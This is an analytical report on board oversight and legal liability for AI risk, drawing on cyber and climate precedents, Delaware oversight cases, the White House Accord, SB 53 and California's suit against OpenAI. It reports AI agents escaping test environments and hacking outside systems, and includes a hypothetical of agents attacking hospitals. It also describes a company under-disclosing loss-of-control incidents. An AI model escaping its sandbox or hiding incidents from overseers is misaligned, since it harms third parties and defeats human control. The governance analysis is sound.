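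The Center for Audit Quality, which represents accounting firms, surveys audit committee members each year with Deloitte. In the 2025 survey, the full board most often oversaw AI (58 percent), and 6 percent of respondents did not know who did, down from 17 percent a year earlier (Center for Audit Quality, 2025). Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, published in September 2026 with close to 250 responses, found that 82 percent still described their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited. In November, the *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) reported that directors expected keeping pace with AI and other new technology to be their biggest challenge. The accounting firms that ran these surveys sell advice on the problem, but directors have little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance.

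The management of AI below board level looks rather like Equifax before the breach. EY (2026) surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion and reported that controls were not keeping pace with the use of AI. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98 percent of the companies had a formal AI policy, but 26 percent could not detect unauthorised AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, on their own systems. At companies that were testing or using agents, 47 percent of respondents said that someone had bypassed governance to meet a deadline. A director at such a company could receive a dashboard showing that every approved AI system met the policy, without seeing the systems that nobody had approved.

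More encouragingly, the survey found that 92 percent of companies that formally reviewed AI projects identified problems, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. A director who wants to know whether oversight works could ask when a review last stopped or altered a project.

Defenders of boards reply that structures take years to mature, and that cyber practice did improve. Niemann's figures support them. Among the Fortune 100 companies that EY reviewed, the share that said they rehearsed for a cyberattack rose from 3 percent in 2019 to 58 percent in 2025, and the share following an outside security framework rose from 4 to 73 percent. The SEC's rule took effect in between, so some companies may only have started describing what they already did. But a rehearsal is a concrete event, and false claims about one carry legal risk, so much of the change is probably real. It is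 much harder to tell whether the change reduced breaches, because attacks also increased.

That record suggests that AI oversight, though weak now, may improve, but slowly. If AI practice in 2025 was about where cyber practice was in 2019, and develops at the same pace, most large companies would be rehearsing for AI failures around 2031. AI may speed this up by helping directors. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that AI tools can narrow the gap between what managers know and what part-time directors can analyse. Such tools would help most when the facts are hard to find in a long board paper, and would have helped less at Equifax, where the inventory did not exist.

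Over the next two years, boards will probably keep assigning AI to committees faster than directors learn about it. More than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies will probably name a committee for AI in their 2027 filings, while at least half of the audit committee members in that year's Center for Audit Quality survey still call their AI oversight emerging or limited. If fewer than half do, boards are learning about AI faster than they did about cyber risk.

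### The White House Accord

The main agreement on board oversight for AI developers is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). President Donald Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, which largely match the three lines model.

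| Layer in the accord | Counterpart in the three lines model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use | First line | Little |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems found | Second line and internal audit | The accord puts both jobs in one layer |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | None; outside auditors are additional to the three lines | The accord makes the outside check a standard layer |
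| An independent committee of the board | The board | The accord asks for a separate committee |

The controls are supposed to cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from breaking into other systems. The board committee should receive reports from the teams running the controls and from internal and external auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed. Judging by Equifax, these several routes to the board may be the accord's most useful feature, because they make it harder for one executive to filter what directors hear. The internal auditors may be less secure than they would be under the three lines model, since Mascellino doesn't say that the board can hire and fire their head.

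The accord has no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements, although it allows that governments might eventually write its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A company that ignores the accord risks embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit if it has told investors that it complies.

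On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI already had something close to the accord's top layer, a Safety and Security Committee that its board empowered in 2024 to delay a model's release over safety concerns. Basu's summary of the report leaves open whether the warnings reached that committee. If they did not, the case resembles Equifax, where the company knew of a weakness and the board's committee made no visible difference. If they did, the committee was informed and either disagreed with the warnings or chose not to use its power.

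The evidence is much stronger for Equifax than for OpenAI. Congressional staff had Equifax's documents and interviewed former employees, while the OpenAI account comes from one newspaper's reporting. The companies' motives probably differed too. Equifax gained little from patching late except some saved effort. An AI developer that heeds a warning may have to delay a product while its competitors release theirs, so better information alone may change less at an AI developer.

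OpenAI's history shows how hard it is for directors to act on what they know. The board had the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. After the dismissal, nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

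By the end of 2027, most of the accord's signers will probably have named a board committee for AI safety. It is much less likely that any of them will have disclosed a case in which the committee overruled management on a model's training or release. Such a disclosure would be good evidence that the accord leads signers to do more than name a committee.

### Investor pressure, and companies that are immune to it

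Shareholders can replace directors who ignore a risk. The best-known climate example is the oil company ExxonMobil. In May 2021, three of the four candidates put forward by Engine No. 1, a small investment firm with about 0.02 percent of the shares, won seats on the twelve-member board. The firm had argued that Exxon's returns had been poor and that it had no credible plan for a world that burned less oil. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest fund managers, supported some of the candidates.

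Exxon made some changes afterwards. In January 2022 it announced an aim of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which leaves out the much larger emissions from burning the fuel it sells. It also bought Denbury, a company with carbon dioxide pipelines. But in 2024 it completed a far bigger purchase, paying about $60 billion for the shale oil producer Pioneer. Its oil and gas output rose from the equivalent of about 3.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2021 to about 4.3 million in 2024. In January 2024 it sued two investor groups to keep a climate proposal off the shareholder ballot, and they withdrew it.

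Exxon's new directors may still have done what their supporters wanted. Many of those supporters cared mainly about returns, and the company's shares rose strongly as oil prices recovered. A focus on returns also limits what investors are likely to demand on AI. In the 2025 season, shareholders put 29 technology proposals to US companies, and nine dealt explicitly with the use of AI, the same number as in 2024, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

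A campaign like Engine No. 1's would be nearly hopeless at most of the companies that signed the accord. Shares that carry ten votes each give Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, and give Larry Page and Sergey Brin a joint majority at Google's parent company. Musk controls xAI, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, is the only signer where outside shareholders could plausibly replace the board. Directors on an "independent" committee at Meta would have no other significant ties to the company, but Zuckerberg could still vote them out.

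Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 gives a Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect a majority of the board. The trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote, so the founders would win even if every other shareholder voted against them. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

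The trust is meant to address the conflict that makes investor pressure a poor check on AI developers. Trustees without shares do not profit when the company releases a model early, and the directors they elect can put safety first without fearing a shareholder revolt. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which should also weaken their financial reason to hurry. But they keep their votes when they give the shares away, so they could end up controlling a company in which they have a fairly small stake.

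Both arrangements depend heavily on the people in them. Exxon's investors could remove directors who performed badly, but Anthropic's public shareholders have no comparable way to remove a weak trustee. In 2023, Anthropic described the trustees as choosing their own successors. The trustees also have the same information problem as any part-time board, because they learn about the models largely from the people who build them. The trust's powers have no end date but can be amended, and public shareholders probably could not block an amendment that the founders and trustees both wanted.

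## Legal liability of directors and companies

Shareholders who cannot vote directors out may still be able to sue them. The usual suit is a derivative one, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf against its leaders. Any money recovered goes to the company. Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are incorporated, has the most developed law on when directors must pay for failing to monitor a risk.

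### The oversight claim

Oversight claims are also called Caremark claims, after a 1996 case about a health-care company accused of illegally paying doctors for referrals. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court set out two ways, or "prongs", to prove one. A shareholder can show that directors set up no system at all for learning about a risk, or that they consciously ignored warnings from the system they had. Both require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Even gross carelessness is not enough, because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for it, and nearly all large companies do.

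Most Caremark claims fail before the shareholder can question any witnesses. The decision to sue normally belongs to the board, so the shareholder must first show why the directors can't be trusted to make it, usually because at least half of them face a serious risk of personal liability. The shareholder needs specific facts about what each director knew, but has no general power at this stage to demand emails or testimony. William Allen, the judge who decided Caremark, thought this theory was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win on.

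*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known oversight claim to survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria in 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled everything it made and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder used his right to inspect company records, and the minutes showed hardly any discussion of food safety. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and managers had not told it about alarming test results. Blue Bell replied that it followed food safety rules and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the board still needed its own system for monitoring food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

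Two years later, a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, survived a motion to dismiss. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety either, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle.

A board can easily protect itself against a lawsuit like the one against Blue Bell's directors by naming a committee, putting the risk on its agenda and keeping minutes. Having a committee largely defeats the claim that the board had no system for overseeing the risk, even if the committee is ineffective. This is probably one reason boards have assigned AI to committees so quickly.

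### The cyber and climate cases

Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016 without knowing that hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since 2014. Marriott discovered the breach in 2018 and announced that the hackers might have accessed the records of up to 500 million guests. A pension fund for St. Louis firefighters sued the directors, and Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the case in October 2021. She accepted that cybersecurity had become a serious matter for boards. But Marriott's directors had received regular reports on it, and when they heard about weaknesses at Starwood, managers told them that repairs were under way.

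The fund also pointed out that Starwood had not met the payment card industry's security standards. Will answered that these are industry standards, not positive law, which is law made by a government. But Britain's data protection regulator had fined Marriott £18.4 million a year earlier for breaking data protection law. Even so, an oversight claim requires that the directors knowingly let the company break the law, and the fund had no facts to show that.

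The SolarWinds case was a harder test because the board had done much less. Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to the company's network management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed the update before the company learned of the attack in December 2020. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*, shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before then. A committee had heard one briefing on it, in February 2019, but had not reported it to the full board.

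Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock called this subpar but dismissed the case in September 2022, because the board did have a system, though a poor one, and nobody had shown that the directors acted in bad faith. He also distinguished business risk from breaches of positive law. Directors may take even large business risks, but they may not decide to break the law for profit. The successful oversight claims had concerned companies that broke laws, such as food safety rules, whereas SolarWinds was the victim of somebody else's crime. The shareholders cited the SEC's 2018 guidance, but it concerns only disclosure. Glasscock could imagine an extreme case in which ignoring a business risk would amount to bad faith, but he did not think this was one. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

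Climate activists fared no better in England, where the legal test is different. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court for permission to sue its directors over their climate strategy. ClientEarth argued that the strategy fell short of the Paris Agreement's goals and exposed Shell to heavy losses as the world moved away from oil. Mr Justice Trower refused permission twice. He reasoned that directors must balance many considerations, and that ClientEarth had not shown that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's plan. He found no agreed method for cutting emissions by which to judge the directors. He also doubted that a charity with so few shares was suing for the benefit of the company.

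ClientEarth's case against Shell's directors was difficult because Shell had a climate plan. Courts in both countries are willing to examine whether directors paid attention to a risk, but are very reluctant to judge the quality of their decisions. Directors are therefore much safer legally if they adopt a weak AI safety plan than if they have none.

### Misleading statements

Companies face a greater legal risk from what they say about a danger than from the danger itself. The SolarWinds oversight claim failed in Delaware, but investors also sued the company in federal court in Texas for misleading them about its security. That case survived a motion to dismiss, and SolarWinds settled it for $26 million in 2022. A similar suit against Marriott failed. But investors need to show only that somebody knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement, and they can often find the statement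 on the company's own website.

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and, unusually, its security chief, Timothy Brown. The company said on its website that it used strong passwords and tightly controlled who could log in, while internal documents described serious weaknesses in both. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He found that the company had warned investors clearly enough in its risk factors, and he rejected the SEC's argument that weak cybersecurity broke a law on accounting controls. He let the fraud claim over the website statement proceed.

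In November 2025, before that claim reached trial, the SEC under Atkins dropped the whole case and gave up the right to bring it again. Cyber executives and lawyers had widely criticised the case as overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026). In that article, Ilona Cohen, a lawyer at the security company HackerOne, read the decision as the SEC giving up the role of "cyber auditor" while continuing to police the accuracy of disclosures. This distinction is close to the one Engelmayer had drawn.

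For climate, the comparable offence is greenwashing, exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product or company is. DWS, a German asset manager, claimed that environmental and social concerns were part of its "DNA". Its former sustainability chief, Desiree Fixler, said publicly in 2021 that the company was overstating how much of its money it invested this way. DWS had reported €459 billion of such assets for 2020, and a year later, under a stricter definition, it reported about €115 billion. The authorities did not need a climate disclosure rule to bring cases over the claims. DWS's US subsidiary paid the SEC $19 million in September 2023, and DWS paid €25 million in 2025 to settle with prosecutors in Frankfurt.

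The 2024 settlements with Delphia and Global Predictions applied the same approach to AI. Delphia had told clients that it used machine learning on their personal data to pick investments, but it had no such system. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser, a claim it could not support. The penalties would be negligible for a large company.

SEC enforcement director David Woodcock has signalled that the agency will continue this approach. "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information," he told Reuters in October 2026, as EconoTimes reports. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the agency is looking for people who use AI to cheat social media users and for companies that misdescribe their use of AI.

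Private investors have similar interests. Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, faces a proposed class action alleging that chief executive Sundar Pichai made Gemini 3.5 Pro appear on track while its training results were disappointing.

Harm to outsiders is material only when it costs the company money, so most SEC cases about AI through 2028 will probably concern exaggerated claims about abilities or revenue. A case against an AI developer that played down the danger of its models but did not exaggerate its business would be evidence against this prediction.

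### A warning that directors ignore

Suppose the head of safety testing at a Delaware-incorporated AI developer warns the board in a March memo that experimental agents could escape their test environment and attack hospitals and power companies, causing more than $1 billion in damage. She recommends stopping the tests for six weeks. The directors read the memo, but the minutes record no discussion or decision. The attack happens in June and costs outsiders $2 billion. The company loses $400 million in settlements and cancelled contracts, and a shareholder sues the directors to recover the $400 million.

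If no statute covers the tests, the shareholder will probably lose. The memo undermines any claim that the board had no way of learning about the danger. The shareholder can argue that the directors ignored a warning, but they could lawfully have decided to take the risk it described. The case is still stronger than the one against SolarWinds's directors, who had received no such clear warning and whose company was the victim of the attack. Here the company's own software did the damage. The shareholder might add that hacking is a crime, but the main federal statute covers intentional break-ins, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an AI agent acts without instructions.

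SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which changes the shareholder's claim. If directors also learn from the memo that the tests breach the framework and do nothing, they are knowingly letting the company break the law and can no longer defend their inaction as a business decision. The company can be fined at most $1 million per violation, which may well be less than the cost of a six-week delay. But the shareholder can try to recover from the directors personally whatever the violation cost the company, up to $400 million in this example.

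| What the memo warns of | What the directors do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Danger only | Nothing | Probably dismissed, with some chance of survival |
| Danger only | Ask for a plan and accept a weak one | Dismissed |
| Danger and a breach of the published framework | Nothing | Probably survives |
| Danger and a breach of the published framework | Order a repair that comes too late | Probably dismissed |

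The last row follows from Marriott, where a flawed response was enough to protect the board. This kind of liability gives directors a reason to respond to a warning, but hardly any reason to respond well.

Developers also write their own frameworks, and their lawyers have good reason to prefer vague ones, because a promise of "appropriate" isolation for test models is much harder to breach than a commitment to named tests that a model must pass. Legislators gave up liability provisions to get SB 53 passed, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. The law covers only catastrophic risks, and *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that it did not cover OpenAI's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If there were a memo about an attack of that size, the first row of the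 table would apply to the directors again.

It can also be hard to tell whether a developer has broken the law. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). It will be difficult to accuse directors of bad faith if they have a lawyer's opinion that the company is complying. More legal duties are coming, however. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on safety frameworks and incident reports for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

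### Oversight claims over AI so far

*Rosen v. Pichai* is the closest thing to an oversight claim against an AI developer's board. Phil Rosen, an Alphabet shareholder, filed it in a federal court in California on November 11, 2026, and no court has tested its claims. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 74-page complaint against 13 of Alphabet's directors and executives. Rosen alleges that they let Google train its models on pirated books, copied music and recorded voices. He wants damages for the company and better board oversight of compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law. He also argues that Alphabet overpaid when it bought back $169.6 billion of its own shares, because investors did not know about the legal risk.

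Rosen's lawyers based the claim on specific laws, as the SolarWinds decision would suggest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026), they allege that the directors acted in bad faith and that earlier lawsuits by authors and artists had put them on notice. The claim is weakest on proving that the directors knowingly broke the law. In 2025 two federal judges in California ruled, in separate cases, that training models on books was lawful fair use, although one of them held that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. While the law is this unsettled, directors can say they believed the training was legal. Much of the complaint also accuses them of choosing an unlawful strategy, which is a different charge from failing to notice one. Apple's directors face a similar suit, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*.

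If Rosen gets anything, it will more likely be new procedures than money from Pichai. In 2025, Alphabet settled an earlier derivative suit over antitrust violations by agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to set up a board compliance committee.

No shareholder is publicly known to have brought an oversight claim over a model that escaped control or harmed third parties. This is perhaps partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have had few shareholders who want to sue, since a private investor waiting for a stock market listing has little to gain from a public dispute. A listing would give Anthropic thousands of shareholders, and therefore many more potential plaintiffs.

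OpenAI's directors could also face action from state attorneys general, who supervise charities, including the foundation that controls the company. In October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, let OpenAI restructure after securing concessions that included a promise to prioritise safety, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Critics behind the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* object that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. An attorney general who thought the directors were breaking the agreement could act without owning shares or showing that the company had lost money.

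The first oversight claim over AI to survive a motion to dismiss will probably be based on an alleged violation of a specific statute, such as a copyright, privacy or AI safety law. If a Delaware court allows a claim to proceed because a model was dangerous, even though no law was broken, courts are not treating AI risk as they have treated cyber risk.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two broad, older laws on its first page. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance statute lets officials stop conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. That page doesn't cite SB 53, although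 a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

Much of the case concerns misleading statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while it removed their safeguards, broke its internal policies and missed signs that agents had already escaped. He says OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Unlike the SEC, Bonta doesn't need to show that any of this mattered to investors.

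The nuisance claim goes further, because it treats the testing itself as the wrong. Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In California, three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million over lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it did not want nuisance law used to regulate products. Bonta's claim may fare better than the opioid one, since it concerns something OpenAI did on its own computers that affected another party, which is close to the disputes between neighbours that nuisance law originally covered.

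The suit also has a climate precedent. In September 2023 Bonta sued ExxonMobil, Shell and other oil companies in the same San Francisco court, again for deception and public nuisance. Causation is hard to prove in that case because emissions from all over the world contribute to a fire or flood in California. It is much easier to prove against OpenAI, because its agents left records.

OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pointing to other labs is a weak defence against the charge of deception, though it may persuade a judge that the problem calls for industry-wide rules. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California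 sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counts 80 violations, one for each incident, the total is $400,000. If it counts each person who received a misleading statement, the total could run to billions. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, calculated largely by counting individual communications. Bonta also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests models, which may matter more than the money.

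Other plaintiffs are using similar laws. Four advocacy groups have sued five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Since 2004, private plaintiffs under that law have had to show that they themselves lost money or property, which may end the groups' suit early. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users and named Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Being sued personally gives an executive more to fear than a fine paid by the company.

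### Why Delaware keeps director liability weak

Delaware deliberately weakened director liability. In 1985 its Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, personally liable for approving a sale of the company too hastily. Insurance for directors, already expensive, became harder to get, and companies warned that good people would refuse to serve on boards. In 1986 the legislature let companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness.

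The economic argument is that personal liability can lead directors to reject risks that shareholders would accept. Take a project with a 99 percent chance of earning $100 million and a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion. On average it earns $89 million, so shareholders who own many companies would want it to go ahead. A director who might have to pay for the loss and would get almost none of the gain would vote no. Judges also see only the projects that failed, and in hindsight a 1 percent risk can look obvious.

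This reasoning works well for AI user companies, which bear most of the harm themselves, but much less well for AI developers, because it leaves out people who are not shareholders. Suppose the bad outcome in the same project also costs strangers $20 billion that the company cannot pay. Shareholders still expect to gain $89 million on average, but society expects to lose $111 million. Some of those strangers own shares in the company through their pension funds, and one could argue that directors should consider their other losses too. A Delaware court rejected roughly that argument from a Meta shareholder in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to investors as owners of that one company.

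Making oversight claims easier to win would not close this gap, because a derivative suit recovers only what the company lost. In the example, directors would be liable for at most $1 billion, and nobody would be liable to the strangers for the other $20 billion. Specific legal duties for developers would help more because they protect outsiders directly. Under the rule that defeated the SolarWinds shareholders, directors also could not knowingly ignore those duties.

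## Annual risk disclosure

An annual report should warn shareholders of a danger while they can still sell their shares or press the board to act, whereas shareholder lawsuits come after the damage. Managers know far more than investors about how well a company could withstand a cyberattack or a flood. Regulators require disclosure to narrow this gap, which economists call information asymmetry.

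In the simplest theory, companies would disclose their risks without any rule requiring it. Suppose three software companies expect to lose $1 million, $5 million and $9 million from cyberattacks. Investors who can't tell them apart take the average, $5 million, off the value of each. The safest company can therefore gain $4 million by proving that its expected loss is only $1 million. Investors then know that the other two companies' expected losses average $7 million, so the middle company gains $2 million by disclosing its own. Investors can then infer that the third company expects to lose $9 million, even if it discloses nothing.

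In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that this process stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose that disclosing convincing detail about a company's defences also helps attackers, costing the company $3 million. The safest company still gains by disclosing. The middle one would lose $3 million to gain $2 million, so it doesn't disclose, and investors can't distinguish it from the worst.

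That is a good argument for a mandate, but it also shows how a mandate can fail. A regulator can make the middle company write a section on cybersecurity, but can't easily make that section useful. Boilerplate is the easiest way to comply, and courts make it safer too. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite Cazier and colleagues (2021), who found that judges and regulators were less likely to call risk factors inadequate when the text was long and standardised.

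### How researchers measure quality

The easiest way to study disclosure is to count how many companies mention a risk. *Automated Identification of Climate Risk Disclosures in Annual Corporate Reports* (2021), which analysed 337 European firms, argues that such counts leave the quality of the information largely unclear. Haapamäki and Sihvonen applied three measures of the text itself to the cybersecurity disclosures in Item 1C.

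- Length is the number of words. The average section had 739.
- Redundancy, or "bloat", is the share of the text that disappears when a language model summarises it. If the original has *L* words and the summary has *S*, bloat is (*L* − *S*)/*L*. The average was 0.59, so a typical section shrinks to about 300 words.
- Specificity is the number of concrete details, such as names, dates, amounts and abbreviations, divided by the number of words. The average was 0.05, or one detail in every twenty words.

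The specificity score is easy to inflate. The software counts the name of a security standard the same way it counts the name of a vulnerable system, even though hundreds of companies may cite the same standard. Bloat and specificity also tended to rise together, because companies that put more effort into the section added both details and padding.

Another approach is to measure how investors react to the filing. Researchers take a share's return over the three days around the filing and subtract the market's return. If the share falls 3 percent while the market falls 1 percent, the abnormal return is −2 percent. They ignore the minus sign, since an informative report can contain good or bad news, and check whether better-written reports move prices more. Better-written disclosures of ordinary risk factors sometimes do. Hope and colleagues (2016) found that prices reacted more strongly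 when the risk factors were more specific.

### The first year of Item 1C

Haapamäki and Sihvonen found that the 3,440 companies in their study had not simply moved old text under a new heading. The median company kept about 26 sentences on cybersecurity in its risk factors and added 29 in Item 1C. About 76 percent of the cybersecurity sentences in risk factors described what might go wrong, compared with 13 percent in Item 1C, where companies wrote mostly about their procedures and the roles of the board and managers. The rule worked in the sense that investors received information that companies had not previously put in their annual reports.

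The table shows which companies wrote longer or more specific sections, after allowing for the other characteristics in the study.

| Company characteristic | Length | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Higher market value | Longer | Higher |
| More profitable | Longer | Higher |
| Board has a risk committee | Longer | Higher |
| Similar companies write more, or more specifically | Longer | Higher |
| More shares held by institutions | Longer | No clear difference |
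| Technology company | Longer | No clear difference |
| More legal language in the previous annual report | Shorter | Lower |
| Earlier cyber incident | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Known weakness in IT controls | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The length of these sections varied more with company size than with industry. Companies worth over $10 billion wrote about 900 words, and those worth less than $10 million wrote about 500. Haapamäki and Sihvonen's summary lists technology companies among the groups that did not differ, but their regressions show that these companies wrote sections about 11 percent longer. All the characteristics together explained less than a fifth of the variation in length, so much of it probably depends on who drafted the section and what template they used.

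When cyber disclosure was voluntary, a breach was among the best predictors that a company would say more. The most striking result is that this effect disappeared under the mandate, when companies that had been attacked wrote sections no longer and no more specific than those that had not. Haapamäki and Sihvonen argue that because every company must now describe its procedures, a breached company has less reason to stand out by describing its repairs. This is plausible. Whatever the reason, investors can infer little from the length or detail of Item 1C about which companies have learned from an attack.

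Li and colleagues (2018) found that few companies mentioned cyber risk before the SEC issued its first cyber guidance in 2011, and that those that did were more likely to suffer an incident later. After the guidance, far more companies mentioned the risk, and a mention, one of the few signals investors had, became a weaker predictor of incidents.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen tested the price reaction at 1,204 companies, after excluding those whose filings came too close to their earnings announcements. The length, redundancy and specificity of the section had no detectable link with price movements or trading volume. The result was the same for companies with earlier incidents and for those in high-risk industries. They also compared earnings calls, in which analysts question managers, at US companies and at foreign companies that the rule did not cover, and found no measurable increase in analysts'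 interest in cybersecurity.

In another test, people downloaded amendments that added a forgotten Item 1C an estimated 25 percent more often than other amendments, relative to downloads of the original filings. There were only 11 such amendments, so chance could easily explain the difference, and the test was unlikely to detect any effect that wasn't very large.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen offer two explanations for investors' weak response. The sections may be mostly compliance text, which investors rightly ignore. Or investors may have already learned what mattered from faster sources, such as the incident reports companies file on Form 8-K, and the annual report only confirms it. That confirmation can still be valuable, because managers who know they must later sign a formal account have a reason to be honest earlier.

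The researchers lean towards the second reading, but the evidence for the first is at least as good. The four industry experts they interviewed thought that companies treated Item 1C as an obligation to satisfy, and that its main benefit was making companies document their own arrangements. Confirmation also works best when somebody checks the report, and auditors do not examine Item 1C as they do the accounts. One could test the two readings by comparing companies that many analysts follow with companies that none follow. If investors ignored Item 1C even at companies without analysts, where they had few other sources, the "already known" explanation would look weak.

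Companies can cite security as a legitimate reason to say less, and the SEC accepted that reason by letting them withhold technical details that could impede their response to an incident if disclosed. But the companies whose previous reports contained the most legal language also wrote the least specific sections. Haapamäki and Sihvonen interpret that language as a sign of exposure to lawsuits. A general counsel worried about lawsuits would cut much the same sentences as a security chief worried about hackers, so an outsider can't tell which concern led to the cuts. A confidential report to a regulator would separate the two motives, since it would keep the details from attackers.

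### Cheap talk about climate

Researchers have studied climate disclosure for longer, and much of their work is based on a voluntary framework. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of large economies, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). In 2017 the TCFD recommended 11 disclosures in four areas: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. It asked all companies to describe their governance and risk management, and to disclose strategy and metrics where these were material.

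Julia Bingler and colleagues trained a language model called ClimateBERT to sort corporate text into those four areas. They found that companies did not disclose much more as a result of announcing support for the TCFD. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of this research, describes the gaps they found in strategy and in metrics and targets, which they called cherry-picking. *Fine-tuning ClimateBert transformer with ClimaText for the disclosure analysis* (2023) reports their conclusion that support was mostly "cheap talk" and that companies disclosed mainly non-material information.

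In practice, a company would explain which committee discussed climate change but leave out how much a carbon tax would cost it. Companies' disclosures under Item 1C also cover procedures more than financial effects, although that rule mostly requires companies to describe procedures. Describing a committee is easy and commits the company to very little.

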